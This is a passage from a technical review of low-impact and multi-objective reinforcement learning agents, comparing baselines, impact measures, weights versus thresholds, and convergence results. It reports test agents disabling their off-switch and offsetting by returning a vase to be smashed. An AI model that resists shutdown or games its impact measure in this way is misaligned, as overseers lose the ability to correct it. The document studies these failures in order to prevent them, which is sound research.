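The *inaction baseline* instead compares the world with one in which the agent never acted. It lets the customer eat, but it creates a different bad incentive, called *offsetting*. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a vase on a belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the agent that had a penalty for removing the vase collected the 50 points and then put the vase back to be smashed, because it would have broken if the agent had never acted.

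The starting-state baseline passes that test, because an intact vase beside the belt is closer to the starting state than a broken one. It can fail when the task is to change something. Suppose a robot earns 10 points at the moment it opens a window, and the potential counts an open window as −1. With a threshold of −0.1, the robot's best plan is to open the window, collect the 10 points and close it again. The same rule that made the agent close the doors makes it reverse the change it was asked to make. The designer could instead reward the robot for each minute the window stays open, but a tight threshold would still give closing the window priority over that reward. Leaving windows out of the potential would work, but the impact reward would then depend on the task.

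Turner and colleagues avoid offsetting with the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing on that step alone. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it off is the same as doing nothing, so the agent has no reason to put it back. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, relative reachability and attainable utility did well with this baseline on the sushi and vase tests.

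Comparing an action with doing nothing has drawbacks too. An action may do its damage only later, as when an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, so the comparison has to include the predicted consequences of each choice. Doing nothing may also be a poor standard. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving.

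### What counts as a deviation

The potential in the doors task is −1 whether one door is open or both, so an agent that couldn't avoid leaving one open would have no reason to close the other. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar fault in an older measure, which depends only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. Under that measure, an agent that breaks one vase receives the maximum penalty, and breaking more adds nothing to it.

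Relative reachability corrects this by looking at every state. If $R(x;y)$ is how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the deviation of the current state $s_t$ from the baseline $s'_t$ is

$$d = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. Take a room with two vases, each intact or broken, which gives four possible states. With both intact, the agent can reach all four. Breaking one vase leaves two within reach, a deviation of 0.5. Breaking both leaves only one, a deviation of 0.75.

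This is a better measure of permanent damage, but in its simplest form it ignores damage that the agent could repair but doesn't. If $R$ is 1 for any state that the agent can eventually reach, an open door has a deviation of 0 because the agent can always close it, so the agent would leave the doors open. A version that gives less credit for states that take longer to reach gives the open door a nonzero deviation, but an agent using the stepwise baseline still has no reason to go back and close it. The 2021 potential is a cruder measure, but it does make the agent close the doors.

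The potential also takes much less computation. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states and needs a simulator to work out the baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical beyond simple gridworlds.

Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. Each has its own Q-value, and the penalty for action $a$ is

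$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. If one auxiliary reward is for polishing the vase, and its Q-value would fall from 10 to 0 when the vase breaks, then breaking it adds 10 to the penalty. The auxiliary rewards needn't have anything to do with what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that as few as five were enough to discourage side effects, apparently because the ability to pursue one goal tends to go with the ability to pursue others.

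The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. This matters when people are about to switch the agent off. Disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this with the inaction baseline, finding that most versions that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while those that penalised any change left it alone. They warn that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making useful changes. Even with gains counted, the version of attainable utility preservation that learns without a model of its environment failed Turner and colleagues' off-switch test, because it compared only one step ahead and missed most of the effect.

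### A weighted penalty or a threshold

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both subtract a weighted penalty from the task reward. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert note in an Alignment Forum post that low-impact research had typically combined objectives linearly like this. The 2021 agent instead keeps impact as a separate objective with a threshold. This choice is independent of the baseline and the deviation measure, so a designer could put a threshold on relative reachability, or use the 2021 agent's impact measure as a weighted penalty on the task reward. A failure in the sushi restaurant is therefore evidence against the starting-state baseline, not against thresholds.

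Krakovna and colleagues prefer a weighted penalty because some tasks require irreversible changes. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, so a strict rule against irreversible effects would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. Suppose each broken object counts as 1 unit of impact and the weight is 5. If an omelette is worth 50 points and takes three eggs, the robot gains 35 points by making it. If the robot walks through a vase to save time worth 2 points, it loses 3 points, so the same weight gives the right answer in both cases.

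A threshold of zero breakages would stop the robot from making the omelette. A threshold of three would allow it, but would also let the robot smash up to three vases while carrying a box across the room. The user would have to set a new threshold for each task, so a threshold on general impact is harder to reuse across tasks than the care robot's threshold on autonomy.

With a weighted penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh the harm, as it did for the factory agent that would trade an injury for paperclips. If the shortcut saved 6 points instead of 2, the robot would break the vase, whereas with a threshold of zero it would still go round.

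Weights are also hard to interpret. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal, which ends the episode. It can then no longer pursue the auxiliary rewards, so the scaled penalty is 1 and the final reward is $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight. At $\lambda = 0.67$ the agent gains 0.33 by finishing, but above 1 it never finishes, even if it could do so harmlessly. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust the weight while the agent is in use, to hold the rate of bad outcomes to a level the user chooses.

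A user could likewise start the 2021 agent with a strict threshold and then relax it. The threshold would at least be in units of impact, such as the number of doors left open, so the user could judge it without knowing how many points the task was worth.

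## Later experiments on learning with thresholds

### Small errors near the threshold

A thresholded agent compares its Q-values with a fixed level, but during learning those Q-values are only estimates. If an action's true alignment value is just below the threshold, a small error can make the action look acceptable. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* reported this as a new problem in 2021. An agent with a single reward loses little reward from similar mistakes, because it only confuses actions whose values are close. But two actions on either side of a threshold can differ widely in everything else, so a tiny error may change the agent's behaviour completely.

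In their paper on value-based methods, Vamplew and colleagues isolated the effect in a test without learning. In the task, a submarine looks for treasure, and richer treasures take longer to reach. The researchers took the true values of the ten Pareto-optimal policies, added errors to them and recorded which policy an agent would choose.

Suppose the user wants the most treasure obtainable within 13 steps, which is a threshold of −13 on time. One policy collects 18.5 points of treasure in 14 steps, so its value is (18.5, −14). It ranks eighth, behind the seven policies that meet the limit. If the agent overestimates every value by 2.5, the trip seems to take 11.5 steps. The policy then ranks first, because it appears to collect the most treasure of those that meet the limit. Q-learning is prone to overestimation because its update rule uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends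 to be too high.

The test compared thresholds with linear weighting and with *Chebyshev distance*, a non-linear rule that measures how far each objective falls short of an ideal value, weights the shortfalls and scores a policy by the largest. Each rule made 1,000 choices with randomly drawn weights or thresholds. When every policy had the same overestimate, linear weighting made no mistakes, because adding a constant to every score leaves their order unchanged. The thresholded rule made many mistakes even when the overestimate was minimal, and almost all its choices were wrong when it was large. Chebyshev distance performed between the two. When the overestimate varied between policies, linear weighting also made mistakes, but they were fewer and less serious than those of the thresholded rule.

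However, linear weighting can reach only four of the ten policies, whatever the weights. The test also scored each rule against its own preferences, so it doesn't show that a user with a 13-step limit would be better off with weights. If the designer knew that every value was 2.5 too high, a threshold of −10.5 would restore the right choice. In practice the errors vary and their size is unknown, so a safety margin would also exclude some acceptable actions.

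### A smooth function instead of a threshold

Smith and colleagues reran the four gridworlds to find out whether a gradual penalty works better than a sharp limit. Their most successful function was SFELLA, short for "split-function exp-log loss aversion". It converts the value $x$ of each objective into

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

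and adds up the results. A gain of 3 adds about 1.4, while a loss of 3 subtracts about 19. A large gain on one objective therefore rarely makes up for a large loss on another, but every change counts for something.

Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average score on the hidden performance measure during learning. The last two columns are for an agent that adds the task and impact rewards, first unweighted and then with the impact reward multiplied by 100.

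| Task | SFELLA | Threshold | Plain sum | Plain sum, impact × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 6.05 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 3.95 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 27.42 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 10.86 |

SFELLA beat the thresholded agent on three of the four tasks. With breakable bottles, some thresholded agents stalled at around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up until around episode 4,000. A thresholded agent gives the task no weight until it meets the impact limit, whereas SFELLA always gives it some. To check whether smoothness was the cause, Smith and colleagues rounded the impact values before applying SFELLA. The average for breakable bottles was 6.61 when they rounded to the nearest 0.01, but only 4.08 when they rounded to the nearest whole number.

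After learning, the two agents did equally well on the doors and both bottle tasks, but in Sokoban SFELLA averaged 4.36 and the thresholded agent 40. An average of 4.36 would result if 19 of the 100 runs learned the safe route, which scores 40, and the other 81 left the box in the corner, which scores −4. The function gives the safe route a higher value (about 3.7) than the corner route (about 2.1), so the low average seems to be due to most runs failing to learn the safe route, not to the function.

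Smith and colleagues also multiplied each reward in turn by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100. They expected SFELLA to cope better because it has no threshold to tune, but the results were mixed. Rescaling the task reward hardly affected the thresholded agent, whose Sokoban average stayed between 10.77 and 10.88, while SFELLA's ranged from −11.05 to 10.86. Rescaling the impact reward mattered more. At a tenth of the usual scale, an open door apparently no longer broke the limit, so the thresholded agent left the doors open while SFELLA still closed them. At 100 times the usual scale, the thresholded agent's average for unbreakable bottles fell to 14.60 and SFELLA's to 18.67. Across the 16 combinations of task and impact scale, SFELLA did significantly better in at least five and significantly worse in two.

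The results in the last column of the table are harder to reconcile with the case against weights. Multiplying the impact reward by 100 is just a choice of weight, and with that weight the plain sum did at least as well as the unscaled thresholded agent on every task. After learning, the two performed almost equally on all four tasks.

The doors task shows why a weight is enough here. Leaving the doors open is worth (45, −1) and closing them is worth (43, 0), so the agent should close them whenever a unit of impact is weighted as more than two points of task reward. None of the four tasks requires a compromise like the care robot's, which no weight can select. The argument that weights can't express some preferences is therefore still valid, but the gridworlds don't test it, and their results are no reason to prefer a threshold to a well-chosen weight. The weight had to be chosen with some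 care, since a factor of 10 was too small in Sokoban, but the thresholded agent relied on a tuned threshold too.

### Averages and single episodes

When outcomes are random, the designer must also decide whether to apply the utility function to single episodes or to averages. The *expected scalarised return* is calculated by scoring each episode's totals and then averaging the scores. The *scalarised expected return* is calculated by averaging the totals over many episodes and then scoring the average. Vamplew and colleagues recommend scoring single episodes when choosing a medical treatment, because each patient cares about their own outcome. A delivery company that cares about its average time and fuel use would score the averages.

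Q-values are averages, so an agent that relies on them can choose the wrong action when it has to do well in each episode. Vamplew and colleagues call this *value function interference*. They give an example with three objectives, where the utility is twice the first value minus the product of the other two. One action returns (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes have a utility of 9. Another always returns (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. The first action is better every time, but its Q-value is the average, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5, so the agent picks the second action. It ended up doing so in all but one of the training trials with a learning rate of 0.7 or less.

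Interference can arise even if nothing in the environment is random. Suppose an agent reaches a state where two actions have equal utility but different vectors, and it chooses between them at random. The Q-value of the action leading to that state blends the two vectors and can look worse than either. When the researchers made the agent break ties in a fixed way, it ended with the wrong policy in 1,493 fewer trials, almost 30% of the total. Some trials still failed, probably because the agent's preferred action also changes as it learns.

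They suggest that the agent could learn the whole distribution of outcomes for each action, instead of the average. They also suggest tracking the running totals and rewarding the agent at each step with the change in the utility of those totals. This second remedy removes the interference and may make overestimates less harmful. But the agent then learns from a single reward, much as a defender of single rewards would propose, and loses the separate values that help it explain its choices and switch between trade-offs.

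### Space Traders

A threshold on averages causes a different problem. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) illustrated it in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* with a small task called Space Traders. A ship carries cargo from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow indirect route, a direct route with a risk of pirates, or an unreliable teleporter.

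| Route | Success, outward | Mean time, outward | Success, return | Mean time, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The user wants at least 88% of missions to succeed, in as little time as possible. The best fixed plan is to go out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units on average. Applying the threshold to each mission would make little sense. A mission either succeeds or fails, so the agent would have to take the indirect route both ways, which takes 22 units.

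Q-learning chooses the wrong action at planet B. A ship there has received no success reward yet, no matter how it got there. The direct return has a 90% chance of success, which meets the threshold, and it is quicker than the indirect return, so the agent chooses it. With a direct return, going out directly would succeed only 81% of the time and teleporting out 76.5%, so the agent goes out indirectly. This plan also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units, so the best plan dominates it. To choose correctly at B, the agent would have to account for the chance that a ship fails to reach B.

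Linear weighting can't find the best fixed plan either, because no set of weights gives that plan the highest score. Choosing randomly between two plans can do even better on average. If the ship teleports out and returns indirectly on 65% of missions, and takes the indirect route both ways on the rest, it succeeds on 90.25% of missions and takes about 13.2 time units on average. Vamplew and colleagues note that many users would prefer more consistent behaviour.

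*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (journal version 2025) studied the problem with 20 runs of 20,000 missions each. Only one run found the best plan. Thirteen ended with the indirect route out and the direct route back, and two ended with a plan that succeeds only 85% of the time. The researchers then lowered the learning rate gradually to zero, so that lucky outcomes late in training would barely change the Q-values. The results became consistent, but all 20 runs ended with the indirect route out and the direct route back.

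They tried three fixes:

| Method | Best plan, constant learning rate | Best plan, decaying learning rate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Ignores ships lost before B |
| Penalty for lost ships | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Fails if the route has an extra stop |
| Statistics on all missions (MOSS) | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Fails if the legs' times are swapped |
| Choosing a whole plan at the start | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Too many plans in larger tasks |

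The first fix sets the reward for a lost ship to −1 and changes the threshold to 0.76 to match. The agent adds up expected rewards, so when a ship reaches B by the direct route, its total is −0.1 because of the risk it took. A direct return would bring the total to only 0.7, so the agent correctly returns by the indirect route. But when the researchers added a stop on the direct outward route, the loss came one step after the decision, the total at B went back to zero, and none of the 20 runs found the best plan.

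MOSS records how often ships reach each state and estimates the average result of missions that don't reach it. The researchers retested it after swapping the times of the two legs, which made going out indirectly and returning directly the best plan. MOSS never found this plan, and with a decaying learning rate it chose the old one every time. Its statistics included ships lost on exploratory moves, which made B seem harder to reach than it was.

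In the last method, the agent picks one of the nine plans at the start and sticks to it. It has no decision to make at B, so the method's six failures at a constant learning rate must come from noise. In one run, the plan of going directly both ways, which succeeds 81% of the time, had several lucky missions in a row and briefly looked best. The method doesn't scale, because a task with three actions in each of 20 states has about 3.5 billion plans.

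### Remembering past rewards

An agent may need to remember past rewards under Vamplew and Foale's fairness rule, which sets utility to the lower of two reward totals. In their example, the first step returns (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and on the second step the agent chooses which of the two to receive. If it remembers the first reward, it can choose the other and always get a utility of 4. Without that memory, it guesses wrong half the time and averages 2.

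The usual solution is an *augmented state*, which combines the agent's current state with the total reward so far. Vamplew and Foale pointed out in April 2026 that such an agent needs a reward signal after deployment, even if it has stopped learning. An ordinary agent can train in a laboratory where motion-capture sensors and thermal cameras measure its rewards, and then work without that equipment, but an agent with an augmented state would lose track of its reward totals without it.

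Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards. In their example, though, the model would predict the first step's average reward, (2, 2), so the agent still couldn't tell which reward it had received, and its utility would average 2. If the agent also has a safe option that always returns (3, 3), it should take that for a utility of 3. They therefore recommend training the agent on the predicted rewards from the start if the real ones won't be available later.

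The low-impact agent mostly avoids this difficulty, because it can calculate its total impact from the current state. Smith and colleagues tried augmented states in the four gridworlds and saw no improvement. The agent must still be able to observe everything its impact score depends on, such as whether a door behind it is open.

### Algorithms with guarantees

Thresholded Q-learning lacks the guarantee of converging to the right values that ordinary Q-learning has under known conditions. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) proved convergence for a related family of algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent maximises the first objective, then the second among the policies that do best on the first, and so on. It treats actions as tied if their Q-values are within a small tolerance $\tau$ of the best.

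The proof for the Q-learning version requires the usual conditions for Q-learning, bounded rewards, and a finite number of states and actions. The agent must either discount future rewards or be certain to finish each episode. The tolerance $\tau$ must also be smaller than any gap between the true Q-values of two actions, which designers generally can't check in advance. If the tolerance is larger, the agent's eventual shortfall on the first objective is still at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 point if $\tau = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

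These guarantees apply to a strict order of priorities, with no threshold above which safety counts as good enough. Skalse and colleagues consider this useful when nobody knows how safe an agent can be in a given environment. Measuring the tolerance from the best action also means that overestimating every action equally would not change which actions fall within it. But strictness can make an agent useless. In a grid with unsafe squares, one of their agents was the safest tested but earned no reward.

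The guarantees also don't cover safety during learning. In a driving test, all the agents had about as many collisions as one that acted at random, though they got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but stopping the car would arguably be better for a safety objective.

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* keeps the thresholds but replaces Q-learning. It identifies a further failure in tasks where a robot's first objective is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad squares. If the only reward for the first objective comes at the goal, discounting makes earlier moves worth less, so only the final move can meet a threshold equal to the full reward. On every other move, the robot ignores the bad squares. Without discounting, every move meets the threshold, so the robot has no incentive to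 reach the goal.

The proposed replacement is a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the policy directly using the returns of whole episodes. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, while avoiding changes that would harm more important objectives. Tercan and Prabhu prove that each sufficiently small step improves the current objective without lowering the more important ones, until no such improvement is possible. The proof assumes that the objectives are smooth and concave, meaning roughly that each has a single peak. This assumption is not generally true of policies that use neural networks. In two maze tasks, 7 of 10 and 4 of 10 training runs, respectively, found a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time.

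These methods evaluate a policy as a whole, so they also avoid the step-by-step choice that misled the agent at planet B. However, most multi-objective versions produce partly random policies, like that of the care robot that sometimes insisted and sometimes gave way.
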